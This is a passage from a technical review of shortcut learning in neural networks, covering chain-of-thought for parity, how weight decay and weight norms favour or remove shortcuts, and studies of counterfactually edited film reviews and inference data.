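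In *Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought*, Kim and Suzuki (2024) analysed training on the parity of an unknown subset of the symbols. They proved that a gradient-based method with no intermediate supervision can fail to learn the subset within a polynomial number of steps if its gradients contain tiny, unfavourable errors. The parities of two different subsets are uncorrelated, so a nearly correct guess of the subset predicts the label no better than an entirely wrong one.

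This can't explain the trouble with ordinary parity, where the subset is always the whole string, so there is nothing to search for. It is closer to the problem a logic model faces, because the model has to find out which facts and rules matter. Leaving a shortcut in the data may not help with this search. *Sometimes less is more*, a 2026 study of noisy parity features, found that transformers often fail to minimise the loss on complex features when shortcuts are present.

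### Written steps

Parity becomes easy if the model can write down its progress. For 11010, it can record after each symbol whether the number of ones so far is odd (1) or even (0), which gives 1, 0, 0, 1, 1. Each new entry depends only on the previous entry and the next symbol, so its sensitivity is 2 however long the string is. Hahn and Rofin's Theorem 7 shows that writing down the steps also keeps each step's sensitivity below a constant for any finite automaton, a machine that reads one symbol at a time and has a fixed number of possible states.

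Their transformers trained this way remained flat even at around 300 symbols. Large language models show a similar contrast. None of the five that Altabaa and colleagues tested solved parity at 128 symbols without reasoning first, but GPT-5, now an older OpenAI model, solved it with reasoning switched on.

Written steps also make the search for an unknown subset much shorter. Kim and Suzuki split the problem into parities of two symbols, then combined those results in pairs until one was left. To find 8 relevant symbols among 16 at once, a model must distinguish 12,870 possible subsets, but a first step involves only 120 possible pairs. When the training loss covered every intermediate result and the model received the correct earlier results, a simplified one-layer transformer learned the task in a single gradient update.

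The logic experiments fit this pattern, though the comparison is an inference. Without the corrective objective, most direct-only models trained on edited copies stayed near chance. But the plain model, trained on the same copies, solved 99.1% of RP problems when it wrote out its deductions. Each written deduction depends on only one rule and at most three premises, far fewer items than the final answer depends on.

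Lower sensitivity can't fully explain why the corrective objective also improved direct answers, because answering directly still requires computing the same function, with the same sensitivity.

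## When the shortcut is the solution with the smaller norm

On ordinary training data, the shortcut often needs smaller weights than the true rule, so weight decay pushes the model towards the shortcut. Combining weight decay with contrast pairs makes sense if the shortcut needs larger weights than the true rule.

A training set of photographs might show 95% of the cows on grass and 95% of the camels on sand. A model could identify every animal by its shape, or it could go by the background and use shape only for the few photographs in which the background is misleading. Both methods fit the training data perfectly. Nagarajan and colleagues showed that the second method can have the smaller norm even when shape alone identifies every animal. They call the cause geometric skew.

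### Geometric skew

The effect depends on how the norm grows with the amount of data. Nagarajan and colleagues computed 50,000 random features of each image in a set of handwritten digits, then fitted linear classifiers to separate 0–4 from 5–9. The smallest norm that gave every training image a margin of 1 rose as they added images. They suspect that larger samples contain more unusual digits, which are harder to classify.

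A handful of exceptions therefore needs a smaller norm than the whole dataset. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that classifying all the photographs by shape needs a norm of 10 and classifying only the exceptions needs a norm of 2. Let the background feature be +1 for grass and −1 for sand, with weight v, and let a positive score mean "cow". The mixed method then works as follows:

1. With v = 1, every photograph with the usual background gets a margin of 1 from the background alone.
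2. On the exceptions the background subtracts 1, so shape has to supply a margin of 2. This takes twice the norm of the exceptions-only classifier, or 4.
3. The combined norm is √(1² + 4²), or about 4.1, compared with 10 for shape alone.

This assumes that the shape classifier fitted to the exceptions misclassifies no other photograph. For the digits, adding that requirement hardly changed the norm.

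The same numbers give a lower bound on how much the largest-margin classifier relies on the background. If v is below 1, shape must supply a margin of at least 1 − v on every photograph, which needs a norm of at least 10(1 − v). The norm can't exceed 4.1, so v is at least 0.59. Moving a cow from grass to sand lowers its margin by 2v, which is at least 1.18, so a cow that had a margin of 1 is classified as a camel.

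In the digit experiment, Nagarajan and colleagues added a two-valued background feature that agreed with the label in between 50% and 100% of the training images and in none of the test images. The largest-margin classifier's test accuracy fell steadily as the training agreement rose. They found the same thing in data on people's habits and obesity. There they chose a training set in which using public transport matched the label for 581 people and contradicted it for 10. The classifier was right for 99.5% of the test cases that fitted this pattern and 57.2% of those that didn't.

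The four-point example of cows and camels at the beginning doesn't have this skew. Shape is always exactly +1 or −1 in that example, so a classifier needs the same norm to fit the exceptions as to fit the whole dataset, and using the background doesn't reduce that norm. The largest-margin classifier therefore gives the background no weight, even if only 1% of the training examples are exceptions.

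Gradient descent may take a very long time to get there, however. For the four-point data, with an exponential loss and infinitely small steps, the weight on the background divided by the weight on shape after training time t is

ln(A/B) / ln(AB)

where A = 1 + 2pt, B = 1 + 2t − 2pt and p is the share of examples with the usual background. For p = 0.9 the ratio is 0.17 at t = 1,000 and still 0.08 at t = 1,000,000. Nagarajan and colleagues call this slow convergence statistical skew, and suggest weight decay as a remedy because it reaches the largest-margin solution much faster. So weight decay should reduce reliance on the background in the four-point data, but with the digits the largest-margin solution itself uses the background.

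### What contrast pairs change

On the exceptions, shape has to supply a margin of 1 + v, which needs at least 1 + v times the exceptions-only norm. The largest-margin classifier never needs a larger norm than shape alone does, so

v ≤ (norm for all examples / norm for the exceptions) − 1

If the whole set needs a norm of 10 and the exceptions need 2, v could be as high as 4, so the bound hardly restricts it. If we add an edited copy of every photograph, with the other animal on the same background, half of the photographs are exceptions. If these exceptions need a norm of 9 and the whole set needs 10, v can be at most 0.11. This is an inference from the bound, which Nagarajan and colleagues didn't apply to contrast pairs.

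Making the exceptions common might not be enough by itself. Only one member of each pair is an exception, so the exceptions could remain easy to classify even if the two members of a pair are hard to tell apart. But the members of a pair share a background, which adds the same amount to both scores, so shape must supply the whole difference of 2 between the scores, whatever the value of v.

The background could still be useful if the edited animals looked less distinct than the originals. Suppose shape gives an original cow on grass a score of 1.5 and the camel that replaces it a score of −0.5. Setting v to −0.5 would make the two margins equal, and grass would count as evidence for a camel. The r2 copies of logic problems could have a similar defect if the edits leave a consistent trace.

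The nearest experiment showed each object against both backgrounds, which made exceptions as common as usual cases and removed both kinds of skew. When Nagarajan and colleagues duplicated the usual cases until they outnumbered the exceptions ten to one, neural networks relied more on the background. Their CIFAR-10 network was somewhat sensitive to the background even on the balanced data. They suspect this comes from how networks learn representations, which the theory for linear classifiers doesn't cover.

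### Memorising the exceptions

A model might also memorise the exceptions to the shortcut instead of using the true feature to classify them. Puli and colleagues studied this in a simple linear task in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*. The true feature is +1 or −1 and always gives the label, so a weight of 1 on it is enough. The shortcut is ten times as large and has the right sign in 90% of the training examples. The remaining features are random noise.

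A linear model with 300 features and 1,000 training examples fitted all its training data but got less than 40% right on test data in which the shortcut usually had the wrong sign. It had used the shortcut to fit most of the training examples and noise to fit the rest.

Memorising the exceptions through noise adds little to the weight norm because random vectors with many entries are nearly perpendicular. If we multiply each exception's noise vector by its label and add up the results, we get weights that greatly raise the margins of the exceptions and barely affect the other examples. In a rough calculation for 1,000 examples, ten exceptions and 3,000 noise features, the shortcut and the memorised exceptions together need a norm of about 0.2, compared with 1 for the true feature alone.

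Puli and colleagues proved that the largest-margin classifier relies more on the shortcut than on the true feature if the exceptions are few enough, the noise features numerous enough and the shortcut large enough. This also explains why heavy weight decay made their model worse. When the weight norm is limited, the model can lower its loss further by using the shortcut and noise than by using the true feature. The shortcut's size matters a lot, because a shortcut of size 1 would need a weight of at least 1 on its own and would lose its advantage.

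*An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations* (2020) reached a related conclusion. Training favoured solutions that memorise less, which led models with many spare parameters to rely more on spurious features, because a shortcut that fits most of the data leaves few examples to memorise.

If contrast pairs make half of the examples exceptions, the shortcut no longer helps in Puli and colleagues' task, but memorising can still help. With 1,000 examples and 3,000 noise features, memorising everything takes a norm of about 0.7, which is less than the true feature requires. Pairs can therefore remove the shortcut's advantage without making the model learn the rule. Memorising more examples takes a larger norm, which is a good reason to generate new edited copies on every pass through the data, as Vompa and Tammet did.

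A strong penalty can help rare groups if the training objective also changes. In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019), Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues trained networks to minimise the loss of whichever group of examples had the highest loss. This failed at first because large networks fitted all the training data, so every group's loss fell to nearly zero. With an unusually strong L2 penalty or early stopping, accuracy on the worst group rose by 10 to 40 percentage points. Perhaps the penalty prevented the large weights needed to memorise the rare groups, so their loss stayed high enough to affect training.

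Puli and colleagues proposed margin control, which limits the margins instead. A classifier that relies on a shortcut has larger margins where the shortcut is right than where it is wrong, so they used losses that rise again when a margin gets too large. In their linear task with more examples than features, they proved that a classifier with equal margins on all examples must ignore both the shortcut and the noise.

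One version of margin control penalises the square of the model's score, which limits outputs rather than weights. It raised accuracy on the worst group from 70.8% to 80.5% on Waterbirds (telling waterbirds from landbirds on misleading backgrounds) and from 60.1% to 69.9% on CivilComments (identifying toxic comments). These are averages of only two runs. A better choice of learning rate and weight decay could also improve ordinary training by more than 20 points on CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs. The best run used large values of both, which Puli and colleagues think kept the margins from growing. Weight decay may therefore reduce a shortcut's influence even where the shortcut has the smaller norm.

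### The claim that weight decay removes shortcuts

Truong and Truong (2026) argue the opposite in *Norm-Hierarchy Transitions in Representation Learning*. They say that shortcut solutions have large norms and structured solutions have small ones, so weight decay slowly moves a network from the shortcut to the structured solution. They reason that a shortcut concentrates its signal in a few features, which need large weights, while a structured solution spreads its signal over many.

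Spreading a signal across several features reduces the norm. A weight of 1 on a single feature has a norm of 1, while weights of 0.25 on four equally informative features have a norm of 0.5. But a shortcut can be spread out too, as when a coloured border covers many pixels.

They also predict how long the change takes. If weight decay multiplies the squared norm by 1 − ηλ at each step, where η is the learning rate, then the time needed to fall from the shortcut's squared norm V_sc to the structured solution's V_st is about

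T ≈ (1/ηλ) · ln(V_sc/V_st)

With η = 0.001, λ = 0.1 and a ratio of 3, this is about 11,000 steps.

The prediction requires V_sc to be larger than V_st, as it is in the paper's formal definition. But when Truong and Truong explain why training finds the shortcut first, they say the shortcut has the lower norm, and they repeat this when discussing large language models. If it does, the logarithm is negative and weight decay does not push the network away from the shortcut.

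The measurements don't establish the order either. Truong and Truong cite norm ratios of up to 37 as confirmation, but the 37 in their detailed results is the ratio between the norms of CelebA networks trained with weak and strong decay, so it shows only that stronger decay makes weights smaller.

Their main experiment added a coloured border to each image in CIFAR-10, which has ten classes. In training, the border's colour matched the class 95% of the time. The test images had no border, so a network that relied on it would do badly. Accuracy on these images, in percent, was:

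| Weight decay | Small network | ResNet18 | ResNet18 with batch normalisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 58–69 | 60.0 | 73.9 |
| Intermediate | 55–58 | 69.8 | 78.1 |
| Strong | 26–44 | 49.5 | 74.7 |

For the small network, the weak range covers decay strengths of 0.001 to 0.01, the intermediate range 0.05 to 0.3 and the strong range 0.5 to 1. The ResNet18 networks, which are larger, used 0.01, 0.1 and 1.

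The small network did no better with intermediate decay than with weak decay, although the thesis predicts that it would move away from the shortcut. Strong decay may have stopped it from learning much, so its low accuracy there doesn't show that it moved towards the shortcut. Both larger networks did best with intermediate decay, which fits the thesis better.

A network can still rely on the shortcut after a large fall in its weight norm. With batch normalisation and intermediate decay, ResNet18's norm fell by 66% from its peak. With group normalisation, a different rescaling method, it fell by 67%, but accuracy without the border was only 50.5%.

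The number of exceptions mattered far more. With decay fixed at 0.1, the small network scored 78.2% when the border matched the class in half of the training images, 58.5% when it matched in 95%, and 10.2% (about chance) when it always matched. Geometric skew would explain this equally well, because the shortcut reduces the weight norm less as exceptions become more common.

Stronger weight decay didn't help on two other datasets. Worst-group accuracy fell from 89.1% to 87.0% on CelebA and stayed between 7% and 9% on Waterbirds. Truong and Truong say that the norms of shortcut and non-shortcut solutions aren't cleanly separated on these datasets. They introduced the condition of clean separation to explain where their predictions fail, which makes the thesis hard to refute.

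### What grokking shows about norms

Better evidence comes from grokking, in which a network fits its training data perfectly but fails on new examples, then suddenly succeeds on them after much more training. *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (Varma, Shah and colleagues, 2023) attributes this to two competing solutions. Memorisation is quick to learn, while the general rule takes longer but can produce equally strong outputs with a smaller norm. Weight decay therefore gradually replaces memorisation with the rule.

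They tested this on one-layer transformers that learned addition modulo 113, and measured the norm of each solution separately. To measure memorisation, they trained networks on random labels, which can only be memorised. To measure the general rule, they trained networks on large datasets and checked that nearly all of the output came from a known trigonometric method. As the dataset grew, the memorising networks needed larger norms to produce outputs of a given strength, while the networks that had learned the general rule needed the same norm at every dataset size.

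Below a critical dataset size, memorisation should then have the smaller norm. To test this, Varma and colleagues trained a network on every possible sum until it had learned the rule, then continued training it on a smaller set. When that set was small enough, the network's accuracy on the sums left out dropped almost to zero. They call this ungrokking. The network stopped following the rule even though the rule still fitted every training example.

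The strength of weight decay barely affected the remaining accuracy. The amount of data determined which solution the model ended up with, as expected if weight decay favours the one with the smaller norm.

This seems to contradict the digit experiment, where the norm of the true-feature solution grew with the dataset. The results probably differ because the rule for modular addition is exact and needs no changes for new sums, while a linear classifier on random features only approximates the shapes of digits and has to adjust to unusual ones. A logic model that had learned forward chaining would resemble the addition network. If it had learned only a rough approximation, it would be more like the digit classifier, and more contrast pairs could raise the norm of the intended solution too.

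Norms can't be the whole explanation, because grokking also happens without weight decay, though more slowly. Varma and colleagues suggest that gradient descent's tendency towards small norms has an effect similar to weight decay. They note that efficiency is harder to define for realistic tasks, where many mechanisms each contribute part of the answer.

In *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2025) attribute grokking to a mismatch between the task and the kinds of function that a network's architecture favours. They learned new activation functions (the non-linear operations between a network's layers) for particular tasks. This eliminated grokking on some tasks, and in cases of shortcut learning, different activation functions led networks to use different image features. This explanation may be compatible with the one based on weight norm, since changing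 the activation function can also change the weight norm a network needs to implement a rule.

### Whether training finds the cheaper solution

A solution's smaller norm doesn't help if training never reaches that solution. In Chou and Hoang's odd-or-even task, where the largest of five integers served as a shortcut, two-layer networks usually succeeded when the shortcut was right 90% of the time, but seldom or never did when it was right half the time.

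Contrast pairs would produce the half-and-half case. The integers 3, 7, 12, 5 and 2 have an odd sum, and changing the 5 to a 6 makes it even. The largest integer is 12 in both lists, so the shortcut gives "even" both times and is right once. Chou and Hoang balanced their data without pairing examples, so we don't know whether contrast pairs would make the task easier or harder.

They attribute the benefit of imbalance to "shortcut saturation", meaning that the exceptions dominate training once the network has fitted the other examples. The large gradients from the exceptions may then push the network to reorganise.

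But large gradients from the exceptions aren't enough to move a network off the shortcut. If a network settles on the shortcut, the summed gradients from the exceptions and from the other examples must roughly cancel. When the shortcut is right 90% of the time, the average gradient from the exceptions is then about nine times as large as the average from the rest. In one-layer networks with a single attention head, none of which learned the task, the ratio was 8.8 and the two gradients pointed in nearly opposite directions. Chou and Hoang attribute the higher ratio in two-layer networks, about 17, partly to the reorganisation itself.

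The successful networks seem to have built on the shortcut. In two-layer networks at 90%, attention at first ranked the integers almost perfectly by size (a correlation of 0.98), but the correlation fell to 0.68 as the networks learned to represent odd and even. With balanced data it never rose far above 0.3. Chou and Hoang only observed these changes occurring together and didn't intervene to test whether the shortcut was necessary.

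Imbalance also helped in a task with three labels, where the label was the remainder when the sum is divided by 3. The shortcut was the remainder of the first integer, which is right a third of the time by chance. Two-layer networks with two heads succeeded in 93% of runs when the shortcut was right 15% of the time, in none when it was right 33% of the time, and in 90% when it was right half the time. A shortcut can therefore help about as much when it is right less often than chance as when it is right more often.

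Balanced data doesn't always prevent learning. When the integers in the odd-or-even task were all below 11, the same kind of network succeeded in all ten runs where the shortcut was useless. The difficulty of the true rule clearly matters. This fits the logic experiments, where most of the models that r2 had stopped from learning succeeded when they learned from written steps.

Chou and Hoang didn't report norms, so we can't tell which solution had the smaller norm in their networks. Many networks returned to the shortcut under stronger weight decay, which looks like ungrokking. But the strength of weight decay made almost no difference to ungrokking, so unstable training may be the better explanation.

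### Comparing the norms

A norm penalty favours the shortcut if fitting the training data with the shortcut and handling its exceptions takes a smaller norm than fitting the data with the true rule. Adding contrast pairs creates more exceptions to the shortcut, but it may also raise the norm needed for the true rule if the model can only approximate that rule.

The method that Varma and colleagues used could test whether the shortcut or forward chaining needs the smaller weight norm on logic problems. One group of networks would train on correctly labelled problems and their edited copies, with enough guidance to learn forward chaining. The other group would train on labels set by a threshold on the number of rules, with some flipped at random to stand in for the exceptions to the shortcut. If the second group reached the same training loss with smaller norms, weight decay would probably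 favour the shortcut. Repeating the comparison with more labels flipped would show how common the exceptions have to be before forward chaining has the smaller norm.

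## Film reviews and sentence pairs rewritten to flip their labels

The r2 heuristic automates a kind of editing that people had already done by hand on ordinary English. Vompa and Tammet say they build on work by Kaushik and colleagues, who paid people to rewrite film reviews and sentence pairs so that a different label applied. The results were good for film reviews and much more mixed for sentence pairs.

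### What the editors changed

Kaushik and colleagues hired editors through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. Each editor received a text, its label and a new label, and had to revise the text to fit the new label, keeping it coherent and making no unnecessary changes. The final data include edits by 518 people, and the study cost $10,778.

A short negative review in *SALAD* (2025), a paper about training on edited text, shows how little has to change. In paraphrase:

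| Original (negative) | Edited copy (positive) | Changed? |
|---|---|---|
| The film is long | The film is long | No |
| It is boring | It is fascinating | Yes |
| It is blasphemous | It is soulful | Yes |
| The reviewer has never been so glad to reach the credits | The reviewer has never been so sad to reach the credits | One word |

The editor replaced three of the review's 14 words but kept "long", although it sounds like a complaint in the original. The negative review contains "glad" and the positive one contains "sad", so a model that treats "glad" as a sign of praise would mislabel the negative review.

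Other editors added sarcastic quotation marks or raised a rating from 3 stars to 8. A label could usually be flipped in more than one way. Two people edited each review, and on average both changed only about a quarter of the positions that either one changed. For the longest reviews the overlap was 16%. Kaushik and colleagues kept one edited copy of each review, which gave them 1,707 contrast pairs for training, 245 for tuning and 488 for testing.

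The second task was natural language inference. Each item has two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and the model must decide whether the premise makes the hypothesis true (entailment), makes it false (contradiction) or leaves it open (neutral). The items came from SNLI, a collection of over half a million. In one item, the premise is that some students are in a lecture hall, and the hypothesis is that they are indoors. An editor turned this entailment into a contradiction by changing the hypothesis to put the students on a soccer field. In another, the premise is that a woman cuts something with scissors, which entails that she uses a tool. The editor changed the premise so that she reads about scissors instead.

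Editors made four edits to each sentence pair. They rewrote the hypothesis once for each of the two other labels, then did the same with the premise. Other workers checked the new labels, and Kaushik and colleagues discarded about 9% of the data. The training set grew from 1,666 pairs to 8,330.

### Training on one version and testing on the other

Kaushik and colleagues trained several models on the original reviews, the edited copies or both. The table gives the percentage accuracy of two of them. The first is a support vector machine (SVM), a linear classifier trained to separate the classes by a large margin, here using weighted word counts. The second is BERT, a language model already trained on a large amount of other text.

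| Training reviews | SVM, originals | SVM, edited | BERT, originals | BERT, edited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,707 originals | 80.0 | 51.0 | 87.4 | 82.2 |
| 1,707 edited copies | 58.3 | 91.2 | 80.4 | 90.8 |
| Both (3,414) | 83.7 | 87.3 | 88.5 | 95.1 |
| 3,400 originals | 85.1 | 54.3 | 90.2 | 86.1 |
| 19,000 originals | 87.8 | 60.9 | 93.2 | 88.3 |
| 19,000 originals and 1,707 edited copies | 87.8 | 76.2 | 93.2 | 93.9 |

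The SVM trained on originals did no better than chance on the edited copies, and the one trained on edited copies did badly on the originals. Training on both fixed most of the problem. Compared with an SVM trained on the same number of originals, the SVM trained on both scored 1.4 points lower on original reviews and 33 points higher on edited ones. BERT trained on originals alone was only about 5 points less accurate on the edited copies, so it had less room to improve.

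A model could score well on edited reviews partly by learning how the editors write. Kaushik and colleagues checked whether a model could tell original reviews from edited ones, the test suggested earlier for the r2 data. BERT classified 77.3% of the reviews correctly, compared with 50% for guessing, so a model could treat the two kinds differently, at least to some extent.

Tests on unedited text are more convincing. Kaushik and colleagues trained models on either the mixed data or an equal number of original reviews, then tested them on Amazon reviews, Yelp reviews and tweets. The mixed data gave higher accuracy in 14 of 15 comparisons. BERT's accuracy rose from 80.0% to 85.1% on Amazon, from 85.3% to 89.4% on Yelp and from 79.3% to 82.9% on Twitter.

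In a follow-up, *Explaining The Efficacy of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, Kaushik, Setlur and colleagues (2020) repeated the comparison on test sets with equal numbers of positive and negative texts. Models trained on the mixed data did better in all 12 comparisons, though some of the leads shrank. For naive Bayes, a simple classifier based on word frequencies, the lead on Amazon reviews fell from 15.7 points to 4.3. The imbalance between positive and negative texts in the first test sets may have exaggerated some of the benefit.

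### What the word weights show

A linear model's weights show which words it uses. When Kaushik and colleagues trained the SVM on original reviews, "horror" was among the words with the most negative weights and "romantic" among those with the most positive. Words such as "script", "minutes", "my" and "will" also had large weights. None of these words means that the reviewer liked or disliked the film.

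Kaushik and colleagues tested how much the unedited words reveal about the label by removing from the training reviews the words that editors had changed. The remaining text fits either label, yet an SVM trained on it classified 57.8% of the test reviews correctly. BERT classified 49.2% correctly, about what guessing would achieve.

When the training data included both the original and rewritten reviews, the irrelevant words lost their large weights. The editors rewrote every review containing "horror" to flip its label but kept the word, so it appeared equally often with each label. Its correlation with the label therefore cancelled, as with the rule counts in the r2 data.

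Both reviews in a pair contain "horror", just as the edited cow and camel share a background, so the difference between their scores has to come from the edited words, such as "boring" and "fascinating". The edited words tend to change in the same direction from pair to pair, so a linear classifier can use them without unusually large weights.

So the change in the weights is good evidence that editing removes correlations, but it does not support the argument that near-collisions make shortcuts need large weights. Film reviews are also an easier case than logic problems, because word counts hold much of the information that decides a review's sentiment, whereas rule counts hold very little information about which rules prove a query.

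### Clues in the hypothesis

The shortcut in SNLI comes from how workers wrote its hypotheses. They received a premise and wrote a hypothesis for each label, often adding a negation to create a contradiction. Román Jaimes (2025), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling*, found "nobody is" 1,784 times in SNLI's training hypotheses, always in a contradiction.

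Such clues let a model classify many pairs correctly without reading the premise. Kaushik and colleagues trained an LSTM on only the hypotheses from 500,000 original items. It classified 69.0% of the original test items correctly, compared with 34.7% for always choosing the most common label.

On items with edited premises, the same network scored only 15.4%. Each hypothesis appears twice among these items, once with each of the two labels it did not have originally. If the network picks the original label, as it does about 69% of the time, it gets both items wrong. Otherwise it gets one of the two right. Its expected accuracy is therefore half of 31%, or 15.5%, almost exactly the measured figure.

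BERT, which received both sentences, also had trouble with edited premises:

| Training items | Original items | Edited premises | Edited hypotheses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,666 originals | 72.2 | 39.7 | 59.5 |
| 1,666 originals and their edits (8,330) | 73.5 | 64.6 | 69.6 |
| 8,300 originals | 77.8 | 44.6 | 66.1 |
| 500,000 originals | 90.4 | 54.3 | 74.3 |

Comparing only the first two rows overstates the value of editing, because adding the edits also makes the training set five times as large. Accuracy on edited hypotheses rises by 10.1 points from the first row to the second, but training on 8,300 originals instead raises it by 6.6 points, so the edits account for only 3.5. On edited premises, they account for 20.0 of the 24.9 points. On original items, training with the edits gives lower accuracy than training on the same amount of ordinary data.

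The equal-sized control for r2 served the same purpose. But Kaushik and colleagues tested the inference models only on SNLI items and edited versions of them, so they could not tell whether the benefit carried over to other text.

### Edited data against fresh data

Huang, Liu and Bowman (2020), in *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data*, ran that test. They trained RoBERTa-base, an improved version of BERT, on three kinds of training set:

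- The 8,300 items that Kaushik and colleagues produced, including the originals.
- 8,300 ordinary SNLI items, for which they drew five different samples.
- The 1,700 originals that the editors had started from.

Each round of training consisted of 20 runs with randomly chosen learning rates, batch sizes and starting points. The main test was MNLI, a set of inference items whose premises come from ten varied sources rather than from scene descriptions, as in SNLI.

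Training with the edited data gave no higher median accuracy on MNLI than training with the same amount of ordinary data, though both did better than training on the 1,700 originals alone. According to Huang and colleagues, Daniel Khashabi and his co-authors had found much the same for questions about reading passages.

Editing existing examples may therefore help someone who can't get more. If they can buy either edits or new examples, they have no clear reason to prefer edits unless edits are cheaper. Huang and colleagues assume that editing an example takes workers about as long as writing a new one.

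Edited items also add less variety than new ones. Huang and colleagues counted the distinct four-word sequences in each training set and found 21,500 in the originals, 42,500 after adding the edits and 60,200 in an unedited sample as large as the combined set. That works out to roughly three new sequences per edit and six per new item. A small change to a familiar sentence may isolate what matters, but it can't teach a model about words and situations the sentence doesn't mention.

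The choice of test set may also help explain the contrast with the sentiment results. Clues such as horror and romance are of little use for judging reviews of kitchen appliances, so a model that stops relying on them should do better on Amazon reviews. MNLI's creators collected hypotheses in much the same way as SNLI's, so some of the same clues probably work on both datasets. A model that has stopped using them would gain little on MNLI, even if it makes better use of the premise. This explanation is an inference that Huang and colleagues did not test.

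They tested robustness on two sets of challenge items. On most categories, models trained on the edited data performed about as well as models trained on the same amount of ordinary data. The clearest exception was negation, where the test adds "and false is not true" to every hypothesis. This leaves the correct label unchanged but introduces a word that models associate with contradiction. Models trained on the edited data did worse here than those trained on ordinary data, and worse even than those trained on only the 1,700 originals.

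The last comparison is the most damaging because the edited set contains all those originals. Huang and colleagues speculate that the edits strengthened the link between negation and contradiction. Kaushik and colleagues' published lists of common edits are consistent with this, since "no" is among the ten words that editors most often inserted when turning a hypothesis into a contradiction. Editing the premise breaks the link between a hypothesis and its label, but asking people to write new hypotheses can bring back the habits that created that link.

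### Adding noise to the edited words

The follow-up by Kaushik and colleagues offers an explanation for the benefits of editing, based on a small regression model. Let x₁ stand for the words that express an opinion and x₂ for the film's genre. Both depend partly on a common cause z, but only x₁ affects the label y. With all the coefficients set to 1 for simplicity,

x₁ = z + u₁, x₂ = z + u₂, y = x₁ + u₃

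where z and the u terms are independent and have variance 1. Linear regression on perfect measurements gives x₁ a weight of 1 and x₂ a weight of 0. But if the model receives x₁ with added noise of variance s, the weights become

3/(3 + 2s) for x₁ and s/(3 + 2s) for x₂

With s = 1 the weights are 0.6 and 0.2, and with s = 3 they are equal. Genre becomes useful because it carries information about z that helps make up for the poor measurement of x₁. Adding noise to genre as well makes it less useful. If both have noise of variance 1, the weights are 0.625 and 0.125.

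Editing resembles setting x₁ by hand, without regard to z. Genre then doesn't help predict the label, so it gets no weight, even if x₁ is still noisy. Text isn't literally noisy, but Kaushik and colleagues argue that learning imperfect features from limited data has a similar effect to noise.

This suggests an experiment. If the edited words play the part of x₁, replacing them with random words in the training data should make a model rely more on shortcuts and do worse on other kinds of text. Replacing the remaining words should do less harm there and might even help. Kaushik and colleagues trained an SVM on the original film reviews after each kind of replacement:

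| Words replaced in training | Film reviews | Edited film reviews | Yelp |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.8 | 51.8 | 79.9 |
| All the words that editors changed | 76.7 | 17.1 | 51.5 |
| All the other words | 78.0 | 74.3 | 81.4 |

The two replacements cost about the same on ordinary film reviews but had opposite effects elsewhere. The 17.1% is far below chance because a model that uses only the unedited words tends to give an edited review its original label. (The 87.8% in the first row is higher than the 80.0% that the same paper reports elsewhere for this training set, so comparisons within the table are safer than comparisons with other results.)

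BERT followed the prediction less closely. Replacing all the unedited words lowered its accuracy on Yelp from 83.7% to 70.1%, though replacing the edited words instead lowered it further, to 52.3%. Replacing 10% to 30% of the unedited words raised accuracy slightly, to about 85%.

For inference, they used a different set of SNLI items, in which people had marked the words relevant to the label but had not edited anything. Replacing the unmarked words with noise never produced a clear gain. BERT's accuracy on part of MNLI fell from 75.6% to 70.8% when noise replaced the unmarked words, and to 53.3% when it replaced the marked words. That comparison is also uneven, because Kaushik and colleagues used only items with at least ten marked words, and many of these had far more marked words than unmarked ones. The same percentage of noise therefore destroyed more of the text when it replaced marked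 words.

They repeated the film-review experiment with words that a neural network had picked out, either through attention or by measuring how strongly each word influenced the answer. The pattern mostly disappeared. With attention, for example, the SVM's accuracy on Yelp fell to 75.9% when noise replaced the selected words and to 74.4% when it replaced the rest. So the human edits seem to identify something more stable than what a trained model uses. Noise experiments can show that the edited words matter, but not that the editors changed every kind of word that matters.

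### Current language models

The accuracies above come from models that are now several generations old. In *DecodingTrust* (2023), GPT-4, which is also old now, correctly classified about 90% of items from the edited inference data, and GPT-3.5 about 75%. Adding the test item's contrasting partner to the prompt raised GPT-3.5's accuracy to nearly 90% and hardly changed GPT-4's.

Language models now also do much of the editing, though automatic editing worked badly in 2020. Kaushik and colleagues tried four automatic methods for reversing a review's sentiment, and BERT trained on the rewritten reviews scored between 61.8% and 78.4% on Amazon reviews. It scored 83.3% with human edits and 80.0% with extra original reviews.

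Román Jaimes later used GPT-5 mini to edit SNLI premises while leaving the hypotheses unchanged, and kept only the edits that a panel of language models unanimously accepted. Fine-tuning a small model on 14,631 of these edits, together with original items, raised its pair accuracy from 63.5% to 81.0%, while its accuracy on ordinary items fell slightly, from 89.4% to 88.4%. However, the test pairs came from the same editing process, so the model may have gained some of its pair accuracy by becoming familiar with the style of the edits.

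Machine edits can also be too easy for a classifier. In *Zero-shot LLM-guided Counterfactual Generation* (2024), a sentiment classifier scored 95.4% on film reviews edited by GPT-4o but 84.8% on reviews edited by experts, although GPT-4o and the experts had changed about the same amount of text.

Making more edits, or smaller ones, doesn't always help either. *CREST* (2023) reports that adding machine edits equal in number to 4% of a film-review dataset improved accuracy on every other kind of text tested, while adding 85% began to reduce accuracy. In *NeuroCounterfactuals* (2022), machine edits that changed more of each review than necessary did better than the human edits on most tests with other kinds of text. This fits the finding about variety in the inference data and suggests that the two members of a pair don't need to be as similar as possible.

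There is less evidence about training large language models themselves on such pairs. *COFFEQA* (2026) reports that this use has received limited attention. *Macro* (2026) tested machine edits from three sources on two text-classification tasks. Only the best source consistently improved the model, and one of the others lowered its accuracy on both tasks.

In *Counterfactual Pairwise Augmentation Improves Small Pointwise LLM Judges*, Zangooei, Robati Shirzad and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, to judge whether a response meets a criterion such as correctness. For each training example, one language model wrote a response that should receive the opposite label, and another checked it. The judge then learned from the original examples and from questions about which of the two responses met the criterion. Its average score over six criteria rose from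 87.9 to 90.4 on a 0-to-100 scale that weights both labels equally.

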